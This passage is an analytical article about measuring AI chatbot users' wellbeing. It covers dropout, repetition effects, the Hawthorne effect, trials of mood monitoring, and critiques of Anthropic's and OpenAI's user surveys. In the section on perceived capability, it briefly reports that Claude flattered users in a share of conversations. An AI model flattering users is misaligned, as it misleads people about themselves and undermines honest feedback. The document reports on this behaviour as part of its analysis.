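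Dropout doesn't always raise a product's average wellbeing score. A lonely user may make friends and stop needing the assistant, leaving lonelier people in the sample. In the German and Swiss panels, people about to leave tended to be less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed, so dropout hid part of the drift. When Van Landeghem counted only newcomers who would stay for at least three more years, their advantage in western Germany in 2006 grew from 0.49 to 0.57 points. In the life satisfaction experiment on Prolific, by contrast, people who didn't return had started out slightly more satisfied than those who did (6.56 compared with 6.26).

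### Splitting a fall in loneliness

In this invented example, a company reports that its users' loneliness scores fell from 5.0 to 4.2 after it asked them about loneliness once a week for four weeks. To find out what caused the fall, it would need to randomly assign new sign-ups to three groups of 10,000. The weekly group gets the product and answers the question every week. The week-four group gets the product but isn't asked the question until week four. The waiting group gets the same question by email in week four and gets the product only after that week.

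| Average loneliness, 0–10 | Week one | Week four |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly group, everyone who answered | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Weekly group, only the 6,000 who answered in both weeks | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Week-four group, the 6,000 still using the product | not asked | 4.5 |
| Waiting group, all 10,000 | not asked | 4.9 |

Dropout accounts for 0.3 points of the fall. In week one, the 6,000 people who stayed in the weekly group had averaged 4.7 and the 4,000 who left had averaged 5.45. The group's average would therefore have dropped from 5.0 to 4.7 even if nobody had changed their answer.

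Repetition accounts for another 0.3 points. In week four, the weekly group averaged 4.2 and the week-four group 4.5. Both had used the product for the same time, but only the weekly group had answered before. The difference reflects all effects of the earlier prompts, including any real effect on mood.

That leaves the 0.2 points between the weekly group's 4.7 in week one and the week-four group's 4.5. Both are first answers from people who stayed, so neither repetition nor dropout explains the difference. But some of it might have happened without the product, for instance because people sign up when they are unusually lonely and then recover. The waiting group's average of 4.9 suggests that loneliness would have fallen by 0.1 anyway. If the same is true of the people who stayed, the product accounts for the last 0.1:

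**0.8 = 0.3 (dropout) + 0.3 (repetition) + 0.1 (change without the product) + 0.1 (product)**

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the product's effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. With 1,000 people per group instead of 10,000, it would run from about −0.13 to 0.33, and the company couldn't tell whether the product had helped. Even the remaining 0.1 points may not be a real improvement, since they could come from the week-four group's growing fondness for the assistant.

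The week-four group is a fair comparison only if the same kinds of people stay in both groups. Weekly questions about loneliness might drive some lonely users away, and the 0.3 attributed to repetition would then be partly due to dropout. In Anvari and colleagues' first experiment, 21.4% of the people asked twice were missing from the final data, compared with 17.5% of those asked once. The result held when the researchers gave 46 of the missing people in the twice-asked group the highest possible anxiety score. A company could run the same check by giving users missing from its weekly group the loneliest possible score.

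A company that has already collected its data can't create a week-four group. Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping each person's first answer or letting people practise beforehand. Arslan and colleagues consider both wasteful and would rather randomise when people see a question. Dropping the first answer works well if scores stop drifting after it, but in the German panel it would have removed less than a quarter of the drift between the first interview and the sixth or later ones.

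Repeating the question can also distort comparisons between users. If the question appears after every tenth conversation, a heavy user may be giving her twelfth answer while a light user gives his first. If repetition lowers reported loneliness by 0.3 points, she will appear less lonely than he does even if they feel equally lonely. The company can avoid this by comparing only users' first answers, or by prompting everyone on the same dates however much they chat.

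## Whether repeated check-ins change mood itself

A user who rates her loneliness every Monday might become more or less lonely because the assistant keeps asking. Her ratings would then be accurate, but the company would be wrong to credit the change to the rest of its product. The evidence for this kind of change, which many people would call a Hawthorne effect, is weaker than they might think.

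### The factory and later studies

Nobody had formally analysed the data from the lighting experiments at the Western Electric factory until Levitt and List (2011) tracked it down for *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* They concluded that the usual descriptions of the results were "entirely fictional". In those descriptions, the workers produced more after every change to the lighting, even when the rooms got dimmer.

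Levitt and List did find weak signs of a subtler effect. Output tended to be higher while an experiment was under way, and it responded more to lighting changes the researchers made than to natural ones. The workers may have been reacting to the experiment, since brightness alone should have the same effect wherever the light comes from. But managers also made changes at the factory during the research, and the workers could also have been reacting to those.

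*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* left out the factory data for that reason and covered 19 other studies of behaviours such as voting, smoking and cancer testing. Twelve found some statistically significant effect. Combining the studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30), enough to raise the share of people doing the behaviour from 50% to 54%. The randomised trials alone gave 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14), or a rise from 50% to about 51.5%. The studies differed so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect to estimate.

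The review included only behaviour, not mood, though the reviewers thought that effects on emotions might be larger. They also questioned the usual explanation, that people who know they are being studied do what they think the researchers expect. A question can start people thinking about something they had never considered. That could easily happen to a user who has never been asked about loneliness.

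Being in a study can also affect everyone in it. Berkhout and colleagues tested posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose both with and without them, although public health data showed a fall, and this led the researchers to take an interest in the Hawthorne effect. If taking part caused the rise, comparing the two groups could not have revealed it. For the same reason, a trial of check-ins needs some people who don't receive any.

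### How a question could change mood

Asking people about their feelings makes them pay attention to those feelings. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) expected the effect to depend on how good a person is at improving their own mood. People who are good at it can notice a bad mood early and do something about it, while others may start to brood.

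Answering a check-in can also mean putting a feeling into words, known as affect labelling. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* (De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments that link affect labelling with lower distress.

A question about life satisfaction invites people to compare the life they have with the one they wanted. If the user with the landlord letter has forgotten her divorce for an afternoon, "How is your life going?" may remind her of it, while "How do you feel right now?" is less likely to.

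The prompt also interrupts whatever the user is doing, which could spoil an absorbing conversation or give her a break from worrying. She may feel cared for, though that feeling may fade once she notices that the same sentence arrives every Monday.

A wellbeing check-in could change people's mood by asking them to examine, name or compare their feelings or their lives. It could also do so by interrupting them or seeming caring, which any prompt can do, even one that asks whether they are thirsty. Researchers can therefore learn something about the cause of any change in mood by sending some people prompts on a mundane subject instead.

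### Monitoring happiness and naming feelings

The best-known warnings about monitoring come from experiments on pleasant activities. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein reported in 2003 that people who monitored their happiness while listening to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* felt less happy than people who just listened. Etkin reported in 2016 that measuring activities such as walking and reading led people to do more of them but enjoy them less, apparently because measurement made the activities feel like work.

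Both findings are plausible, but they apply only loosely to a weekly check-in. Schooler and colleagues' listeners had to attend to the music and their happiness at the same time, whereas a check-in takes a few seconds. Etkin's participants counted what they did rather than rating how they felt. The findings would apply more closely to a chatbot that interrupted its own story to ask whether the user was enjoying it, or to an app that displayed a running happiness score.

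Conner and Reid (2011) tested something more like a check-in, asking people to report their happiness by phone for two weeks. According to Ottenstein and colleagues, people low in depression or neuroticism became happier when they received many prompts a day, while people high in either became happier when they received few. If this pattern holds, a company's frequent check-ins would help contented users more than troubled ones. But De Vuyst and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their own experiment and didn't find it. Students with more symptoms of depression had much the same emotions over time as students with fewer.

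The evidence that naming feelings helps is also indirect. A user who rates how "lonely" she feels doesn't have to find the word herself. A chat would come closer, because she can write that she is more bored than lonely, or angry with her sister.

Repeated prompts may at least help people recognise what they feel. *Effect of self monitoring through experience sampling on emotion differentiation in depression* covered 79 patients with depression, 55 of whom reported their emotions ten times a day, three days a week, for six weeks. It links this reporting to an improvement in telling emotions apart. In a 2012 trial by Kauer and colleagues, young people with symptoms of depression tracked their moods by phone. Their emotional self-awareness grew, and this was associated with a fall in depression. But people may also find their feelings easier to understand once their depression lifts, so it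 is hard to say which change came first.

Ottenstein and colleagues tested whether more frequent prompts have a larger effect by randomly assigning 313 students to receive three or nine prompts a day for a week. After rating their mood, the students said how easy the rating had been and how certain they were of it, which the researchers used as a measure of emotional clarity. Average mood barely changed, but clarity rose by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale over the week, and this rise did not differ significantly between the two groups.

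The researchers concluded that three prompts a day are enough to make people clearer about their feelings. They may be right, but every student received prompts, so the experiment can't show that the prompts caused the rise in clarity. The students could also have found their mood easier to rate because they had got used to the scale.

### Trials with a comparison group

De Vuyst and colleagues tested whether the effect of repeated check-ins on mood depends on what people are asked to rate. They prompted 90 students ten times a day for a week. One group rated positive emotions, such as cheerfulness, and another rated negative ones, such as anger. The third rated mostly bodily states, such as feeling itchy or needing to urinate. Neither positive nor negative emotions rose or fell over the week. However, the students' negative emotions averaged only about 13 on a scale from 0 to 100, so naming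 them could not have lowered them much.

All three groups also filled in a depression questionnaire before the week of prompts, straight after it and a month later. Their scores fell after the week and then returned to where they had started. The pattern did not differ significantly between groups, so asking about emotions probably wasn't the cause. Initial elevation bias could explain the fall but not the return, since the students were even more practised by then. The researchers suggested that taking part in the experiment might have temporarily improved the students' mood. Alternatively, the setting may have changed their answers, because they filled in the first two questionnaires in a laboratory and received the third by email.

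With 30 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also had no comparison group without prompts. *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life* (Franzen and Lenferink, 2025) reports a larger trial that included one. The trial enrolled 184 Dutch adults who had lost a partner, relative or friend three to six months earlier. Half of them, chosen at random, received five prompts a day for two weeks, while the other half waited without prompts.

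The prompts were much harsher than anything a chatbot company is likely to send. They included questions about how much people had yearned for the dead person in the past three hours and whether life felt meaningless. People answered about two thirds of the prompts. Interviewers then telephoned both groups and asked about symptoms over the previous two weeks. The table shows the average scores; higher scores mean worse symptoms.

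| Symptoms | Prompted, before | Prompted, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | 29.7 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Depression | 9.5 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 21.4 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 19.8 |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, and none of the differences between them was significant. Without the waiting group, the prompts would have looked helpful. Franzen and Lenferink mention two earlier studies of prompts about grief that had no waiting group, and people improved in both.

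The trial's margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest effect, which for grief could be up to about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also found that people with the worst grief at the start were the most likely to improve, and suggested that monitoring might help them. But this result combines everyone who received prompts, including people from the waiting group who got them later. People with extreme scores tend to have less extreme ones the next time anyway, so the result can't show that the prompts helped.

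A separate Dutch trial, MoodMonitor, might have settled the question for mild depression. *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* (van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to randomly assign 160 people to three groups for 12 weeks. The first would rate their mood once a day, the second would rate their energy, and the third would receive no prompts. Everyone would fill in the same depression questionnaire at the start, after six weeks and after 12.

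Data collection was due to end in November 2016, but no results appear to have been published. In May 2025, a copy of the trial's entry on the Dutch register Onderzoek met Mensen still listed it as recruiting. The design remains a good model for a company, but the weather would be a safer neutral subject than energy. The protocol treats low energy as a core symptom of depression, so asking about it could affect mood too.

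### Monitoring with feedback

Apps usually do something with the ratings they collect, such as drawing a graph or offering advice. *An evaluation of the efficacy of two addon ecological momentary intervention modules* tested whether this helps 161 outpatients starting treatment for depression. Two of the three groups answered prompts five times a day for 28 days and received weekly feedback on either positive feelings and activities or negative feelings and thoughts. These groups did not improve significantly more or faster than patients who received only their usual treatment.

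Yet 86% of the people who completed the monitoring would recommend it, so a company that asked only whether users liked its check-ins would have judged them a success.

Long-term monitoring has had similarly small effects. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials of at least three months each, with 1,230 participants in total. In the table, a negative number means that people who monitored their mood had milder symptoms than those who didn't.

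| Symptoms | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mania, in bipolar disorder | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, in bipolar disorder | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression, after 6 months | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression, after 12 months | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

The last two rows come from only two comparisons each, with fewer than 270 people. The trials also combined monitoring with other help. In three Danish trials, a nurse checked the ratings and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse. Any benefit could have come from the nurse, so the results provide little evidence about what monitoring alone would do.

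The trials with a comparison group therefore make large average effects on mood unlikely, whether good or bad. These trials are too small to exclude an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 0.2 to 0.4 points on a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 2. An effect of that size would matter to a company that wanted to report a gain of 0.3 points. But most participants answered at least daily, and a single weekly question should have less effect.

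### People who react badly

Even if mood doesn't change on average, some people could feel better after a check-in and others worse. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed 82 people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Participants answered up to 40 questions four times a day for three weeks. Their positive feelings, negative feelings and suicidal thoughts showed no overall trend.

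Afterwards, 58 of them described how the prompts had affected them. Thirteen said their mood had worsened and 13 said it had improved. Ten said the prompts had triggered suicidal thoughts, and six said such thoughts had worsened. People with more severe symptoms at the start were more likely to report that worsening. Others said the prompts made them notice how bad things were, and a few said they had adopted healthier routines as a result.

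The people who said their mood had worsened did not report more negative feelings as the three weeks went on. They may have misremembered, or a prompt could have upset them for half an hour and the feeling passed before the next one, hours later. The ratings would also show no trend if the first prompt lowered someone's mood and the later ones kept it low. Detecting that would require a comparison group that received no prompts, which the study did not have.

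Kivelä and colleagues cite a 14-day experience-sampling study in which some participants answered questions about suicidal thoughts and others answered questions about negative experiences that didn't mention suicide. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. But Ottenstein and colleagues mention one study of teenagers in which suicidality increased during the monitoring, and another in which happy mood declined among people who had attempted suicide. These changes could have happened without the prompts, but they give companies a reason to watch vulnerable users separately.

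Kivelä's participants also had more support than a typical chatbot user. Each had a personal safety plan, and the researchers informed participants' doctors and called anyone who hadn't answered for 72 hours. A company that sends the same questions to millions of people can't assume its users will be equally safe.

A company could look for mixed reactions without asking users how they reacted, by comparing the spread of mood ratings among users with and without check-ins. Suppose check-ins lower mood by one point for 22% of users and raise it by one point for another 22%, regardless of how they felt before. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.1. Detecting that increase would take nearly 3,000 users with check-ins and as many without. The company could also compare how many users in each group report very low mood.

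### Testing the effect of check-ins

To find out whether its check-ins change mood, a company should randomly choose who receives them and then measure everyone once, on the same date and through a separate channel. For example, half of a group of new users could get a mood question in the chat every Monday for eight weeks, while the other half gets none. An outside organization would then email both halves the same short questionnaire. The trial with bereaved people used telephone interviews as the separate measurement.

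The questionnaire could ask how many days in the past week users slept badly or enjoyed seeing someone. It shouldn't repeat the mood question from the chat, because the prompted users would have had more practice with it. The company should also include users who ignored the check-ins, because people who answer every Monday may differ from those who don't.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2 would take about 6,300 answers from each half. A third group that received a weekly question about the weather would help show whether any effect came from asking about mood or from getting a message at all.

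A survey may also change how well the rest of the product works. Suppose a chatbot company tests a set of calming exercises by asking users about their mood before and after. The first survey might make some users realise how tense they are and take the exercises more seriously. The test would then overstate how well the exercises work for people who never take a survey.

The Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, can detect this. It randomly assigns people to all four combinations of taking or skipping the first survey and getting or not getting the exercises. Everyone takes the final survey, with these invented results:

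| Average mood in the final survey, 0–10 | Took the first survey | Skipped the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Got the exercises | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Didn't get the exercises | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The exercises raised mood by 0.4 points among people who took the first survey, but by only 0.2 among those who skipped it. An ordinary trial would include only people who took the survey, so the company would report twice the benefit that most of its users could expect.

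**(7.0 − 6.6) − (6.7 − 6.5) = 0.2**

This difference between the two benefits is harder to detect than either benefit alone. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a company would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups to detect it reliably, compared with about 1,600 per group to detect a simple benefit of 0.2 points.

The first survey also seems to have raised mood by 0.1 points among people who didn't get the exercises. That gap could reflect initial elevation bias rather than a real improvement, because people who didn't take the first survey answered for the first time at the end. The Solomon design can't separate these explanations, but using a different questionnaire at the end would help.

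### When the chatbot can reply

The phone apps in these trials mostly collected a number and did nothing more until the next prompt. A chatbot can respond to the answer, so its check-in can involve much more than a question. If a user rates her mood 3 out of 10, the chatbot might ask what happened, and she might spend twenty minutes describing an argument with her ex-husband.

She may feel better for having talked, or she may have gone over the argument so thoroughly that she feels worse. Either way, the company would be testing a conversation as well as a check-in. To separate the two, it could randomly assign users to three groups. One would receive no question, another would rate their mood and get a plain "thank you", and the third would rate their mood and get a full reply. Here are invented results from a separate survey at the end:

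| Group | Average mood, 0–10 |
|---|---|
| No question | 6.5 |
| Question and "thank you" | 6.5 |
| Question and full reply | 6.8 |

In this example, asking had no effect by itself, and the replies raised mood by 0.3 points. Without the middle group, the company might have concluded that people feel better when someone asks how they are. It could add a fourth group in which the chatbot offers to talk without requesting a rating. If that group also averaged 6.8, the company wouldn't need the rating to help users, though it might still want the data.

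The company has to assign people to these groups before they rate their mood. If the chatbot offered a longer conversation only to people with low ratings, the people who had one would probably still be less happy afterwards than the people who didn't, even if it helped them. Users who want to talk may also choose a low rating to get a longer conversation, so the company should measure the result outside the chat.

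Some check-ins don't collect a rating. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show a pop-up to people who had been chatting for a long time. Vice's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* quotes the message, which says it is "just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users can dismiss it and keep chatting.

The reminder doesn't ask for a rating, so it can't directly produce a misleading one. It could still affect mood by interrupting people, making them feel looked after, or making them worry about how long they have been online. Taking the break could also change how they spend the rest of the evening.

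To measure these effects, OpenAI could withhold the reminder at random from some of the people who would otherwise see it, and survey both groups the next day. It couldn't just compare people who saw the reminder with people who didn't, since only those in long sessions see it and they may have been lonelier or busier to begin with. A survey straight after the pop-up would miss many of those who took the break, because they would already have left.

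## How AI companies have surveyed their own users

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked users about their lives and compared the answers with records of how much those users chat. Researchers have also published ratings from users of companion and therapy apps, usually with weaker study designs. Nearly all respondents knew whose product they were being asked about.

### Anthropic's study of wellbeing and use

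Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and published the results on 2 December. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language summary, the company combined a questionnaire, interviews by an AI tool, and records from participants' personal accounts with Claude and Claude Code, its programming tool. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and paying subscribers were overrepresented.

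Anthropic's questionnaire covered life satisfaction, people's sense of their own capabilities, their self-knowledge and their relationships. It also measured intentional use, meaning that people use AI by choice rather than habit and feel in control of it. Anthropic wrote the questions itself instead of using validated scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy" to use validated measures, and doubted that the results apply to people outside the sample (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*).

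The figures in the table come from 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the 47-page report.

| Measure | Positive answers in March | Correlation with intentional use | Change by September, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Capabilities | 92% | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |

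All four are ratings of the respondent's own life, and none mentions Claude. But an assistant's help is more relevant to some than to others. A user is less likely to think of Claude when she judges her friendships than when she judges whether she can take on bigger challenges than a year ago.

### Are Claude users as satisfied as everyone else?

About 70% of participants said their lives were going well or very well. Anthropic found this similar to survey results for the American and global public. The company called the comparison approximate because the questions and scales differed, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026).

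Users may rate their wellbeing higher when the company asks, and even a modest increase would affect this comparison. If ratings follow a bell curve and the increase is 0.2 standard deviations, a true figure of 63% would appear as 70%. Users may also have hidden bad news from a company that could link their answers to their accounts, which would raise the figure further. The public's ratings may be inflated too. They came from the World Values Survey, which interviews people face to face in many countries, and people may try to sound cheerful to an interviewer.

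Paying subscribers probably have higher incomes than average, and people with higher incomes tend to be more satisfied with their lives. Claude users could therefore be as satisfied as the general public but less satisfied than other people with the same income.

The 70% figure is weak evidence that Claude users are doing as well as everyone else, but it makes it unlikely that most of these participants were unhappy. The effect of who is asking would have to shift answers by nearly 0.8 standard deviations to raise the figure from 40% to 70%, and none of the evidence on politeness, demand or disclosure suggests that a neutral question about life could produce a shift that large.

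### Why time spent hardly mattered

On Claude.ai, wellbeing barely correlated with how many minutes or days people were active, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users didn't score significantly lower than the rest, though these groups were small. People who used Claude Code more were slightly more satisfied with their lives and felt slightly more capable. Income could explain some of that, since people who earn more can better afford the tool.

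Flattery is a less convincing explanation for this result than for the 70%, because only a shift that grew with use could hide harm.

Suppose the true correlation between life satisfaction and use is −0.1. For the survey to show no correlation, people one standard deviation above average in use would have to exaggerate their satisfaction by about 0.2 standard deviations more than people one standard deviation below average. That is possible if heavy users are much fonder of the assistant. Hiding a correlation of −0.3 would take a difference of 0.6, about the gap that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth produced between two groups by openly asking them for opposite favours.

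Imprecise measurement is a more ordinary explanation for a weak correlation. The records covered only personal Claude accounts, so someone who spent every evening with another company's chatbot could look like a light user of AI. Unreliable wellbeing questions would add noise. Both problems tend to move a correlation towards zero, whether the true relationship is positive or negative.

Two real effects could also cancel out. If people with fulfilling lives find more uses for Claude, but heavy use makes them a little less happy, heavy and light users could have the same average wellbeing. Only an experiment can rule this out. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and found less loneliness in that group (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

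Anthropic's data make it unlikely that heavy Claude users in this sample were much worse off than light ones, though a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The data also can't show how cutting down would affect a heavy user.

### The fall in perceived capability

Among the 624 people who answered twice, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12. The largest drop, 0.12 points, was in agreement with a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic thought people felt they were progressing more slowly, rather than losing ability. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that the capability score fell by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24 and by less in each older group, and that among those 35 and older the change was small enough to be due to chance.

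Users who had grown fonder of Claude and wanted to please Anthropic would have given higher scores in September. Anthropic also published a result it may have preferred not to find. For both reasons, the fall in scores is more credible than a rise of the same size would have been.

But these people were already using Claude in March, and some may have been at their most enthusiastic then. If they later grew less fond of it, the scores that reflect most on the assistant would have fallen first, and of the four, capability is probably closest to what Claude helps with. Agreement also fell significantly for two statements about intentional use, one about controlling how much they used AI and the other about using it by considered choice. People may have lost some control over their use, or become more willing to admit that they had little.

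Repetition could explain part of the fall. In the western German panel, life satisfaction fell by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale between the first and second interviews, or about 0.05 standard deviations. If capability scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the fall Anthropic found is 0.15 standard deviations, three times as large. To explain the pattern by age, repetition would also have to affect 20-year-olds much more than 40-year-olds.

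The wording is another possible explanation. In March, 88% agreed that they could take on bigger challenges than a year earlier. Suppose someone began programming with Claude in June 2025 and quickly became good at it. In March 2026, she would compare herself with a time before she had started and agree strongly. By September, she would be comparing herself with how she was after three months' practice, and might agree less strongly even though she had lost no ability. Agreement with the statement about gaining new skills could fall for a similar reason, since people's learning can slow while they remain as capable as before.

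The interviews could also have made people who talked about their skills notice what they no longer did themselves. Anthropic's AI interviewer spoke with 535 people about skills and 578 about relationships. If Anthropic assigned the topics at random, it could check whether capability scores fell further in the skills group than in the relationships group.

Claude also changed between the surveys. In spring, it clearly flattered the user in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. By September, the figures were 1% and 0.5%. Less flattery might have made people more modest about their capabilities. But this can't be a large part of the explanation, because few conversations contained flattery even in spring, and people who rated their capabilities highly had received less of it than others.

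Dropout did not directly cause the fall, because both averages come from the same 624 people. But people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, so the result describes them less well, and nobody knows whether those who left felt more capable without it.

Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall. If anything, people who used Claude more than before tended to feel slightly more capable, although A News notes that this link was no longer statistically significant after the study's broadest correction. Growing attachment to the assistant would also produce a link in that direction.

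Many young people start a course or a job in September, and they may feel less capable for a while whether or not they use AI. Anthropic couldn't check this because it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Diario TI reports that the company is preparing a study of young people that will include non-users. If both groups answer the same questions on the same dates, the study could show whether young Claude users' confidence falls further than that of peers who don't use Claude.

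### Deliberate use, and skills credited to AI

The study's most prominent positive result was that people who used AI more intentionally reported higher wellbeing. The intentionality score came from the same questionnaire as the wellbeing ratings, unlike the records of use. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, and this alone would create a correlation between any two scores from the questionnaire. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but its links with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

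The link with self-knowledge may partly reflect overlapping questions. Someone who says she relies on her own judgment when making decisions will probably also say she has thought about when to use AI. The link with relationships is more informative, because having close friends is different from using a chatbot deliberately. Anthropic suggested that people who feel disconnected may turn to AI when they could have asked a friend. In the interviews about relationships, 7% of people said they had begun turning to AI instead of other people.

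Age also complicates the result. The average intentionality score rose from 3.54 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over, and younger participants reported lower wellbeing. Pooling the age groups would therefore produce a correlation between intentionality and wellbeing even if intentional use made no difference to wellbeing among people of the same age.

Users may also exaggerate how deliberate their AI use is, for the same reasons they may hide dependence. About 86% called their use a deliberate choice, while 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit. The 38% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

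In the skills interviews, people described benefits they credited to AI, and the results depended heavily on how Anthropic counted them. It found that 80% of the 535 people had improved or gained at least one skill, which could include prompting Claude, while 15% had seen a skill deteriorate. But when it sorted the same interviews by how AI had changed people's capabilities, only 17% had learned skills from AI that they considered their own, and 13% felt weaker or dependent.

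Since the interviewer was a version of Claude, politeness should have raised the number of reported gains and lowered the number of reported losses. The 15% figure for losses is therefore more likely to be an underestimate, although a direct question about lost skills may have prompted some people to think of one. A quarter of people aged 18 to 24 described a skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. This gap is harder to interpret, because younger people may be losing more skills or may be more willing to criticise AI when an AI is interviewing them. They were also less positive about AI in general.

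The people who reported losing a skill did not rate their overall capabilities significantly lower. Anthropic suggested that people may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided could honestly rate herself as more capable than before, and a survey would miss her loss even if respondents weren't trying to please the company.

### OpenAI's survey and its trial with MIT

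OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two parallel studies of ChatGPT in 2025. For the first, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 4 million conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they perceived ChatGPT. The researchers could then compare users' survey answers with their use of the product.

One of the survey's statements was "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend." Some heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode were especially likely to agree. People can agree whether they are happy or miserable, and whether or not ChatGPT has ever helped them, so the statement measures neither their wellbeing nor any benefit they credit to ChatGPT. Politeness could have made people more willing to call ChatGPT a friend, while embarrassment could have made them deny it, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The search for emotional conversations avoids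 both problems, but it measures what people type rather than how they feel.

In the second study, a four-week randomised trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Before and after the trial, participants answered established questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The loneliness questionnaire includes the statement "I lack companionship", which is about the respondent's own life and offers no opportunity to praise ChatGPT.

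Random assignment makes the comparison between text and voice much stronger evidence than anything in Anthropic's study. Most shifts in the answers should cancel out between the groups, unless a warm voice made people fonder of ChatGPT than text did. The results for voice were mixed and depended on how people felt at the start and how long they used it.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better than not using it. If average loneliness fell over the four weeks, the fall could be due to initial elevation bias.

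By the end of the study, people who had used ChatGPT the longest tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it, and less likely to spend time with other people. The researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Users wanting to make ChatGPT look good can't easily explain the pattern. If attached users had played down their loneliness or dependence for that reason, the true links would be stronger than the reported ones.

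This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that use was almost unrelated to how people rated their relationships. The two studies differed in their products, participants and questions. Anthropic's users also chose what to talk about, while many participants in the trial had to hold personal or impersonal conversations every day. Who is asking could shift answers in the same direction in both studies, so that effect doesn't explain the disagreement.

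### Interviews by Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results from the 80,508 people who took part, in 70 languages. Their interviews form one of the largest collections so far of benefits that people credit to AI.

One participant published their full interview in *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer said that it came from Anthropic and that the interview would take 10 to 15 minutes, and joked, "Yes, I'm an AI asking about AI," so it was clear who was asking. It also told the participant that their human perspective was valuable, which may have encouraged a kind reply.

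The order of the questions also favoured positive answers. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* reports that the interviewer first asked what people had last used AI for, then what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Participants therefore thought about a recent use and an ideal future before judging how far AI had brought them towards that future.

Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 users of its Claude chatbot, and 81% said that AI had already taken them at least part of the way toward what they hoped for, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*. This sets a low threshold for crediting AI with a benefit. A user who dreams of having more time for her children could say yes because Claude once saved her an hour, even if she sees them no more than before.

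The sample is so large that chance error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but its size does not correct for who chose to take part. If only half of all users would have said yes, but they were four times as likely as the others to accept the invitation, 80% of those interviewed would still have said yes. Participants had to like Claude enough to spend a quarter of an hour talking to it about AI. ThePrint reports that Anthropic acknowledged several of these limits, including that it interviewed only active users, asked about positive visions first and used its own product as the interviewer. The Decoder's *Claude survey* describes a later analysis of the same interviews, on productivity at work, and warns of a significant bias in the sample.

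The 81% therefore can't be used to estimate how many Claude users have benefited from AI, let alone how many are happier. Politeness, the question order and self-selection all raise it, and the survey had no comparison group to measure by how much.

The criticisms are more credible, because participants made them to the company's own AI. Participants worried about unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and losing their independence or ability to make decisions (22%). Even these figures could be inflated, since a participant who wants to be helpful will try to think of a concern when the interviewer asks about them.

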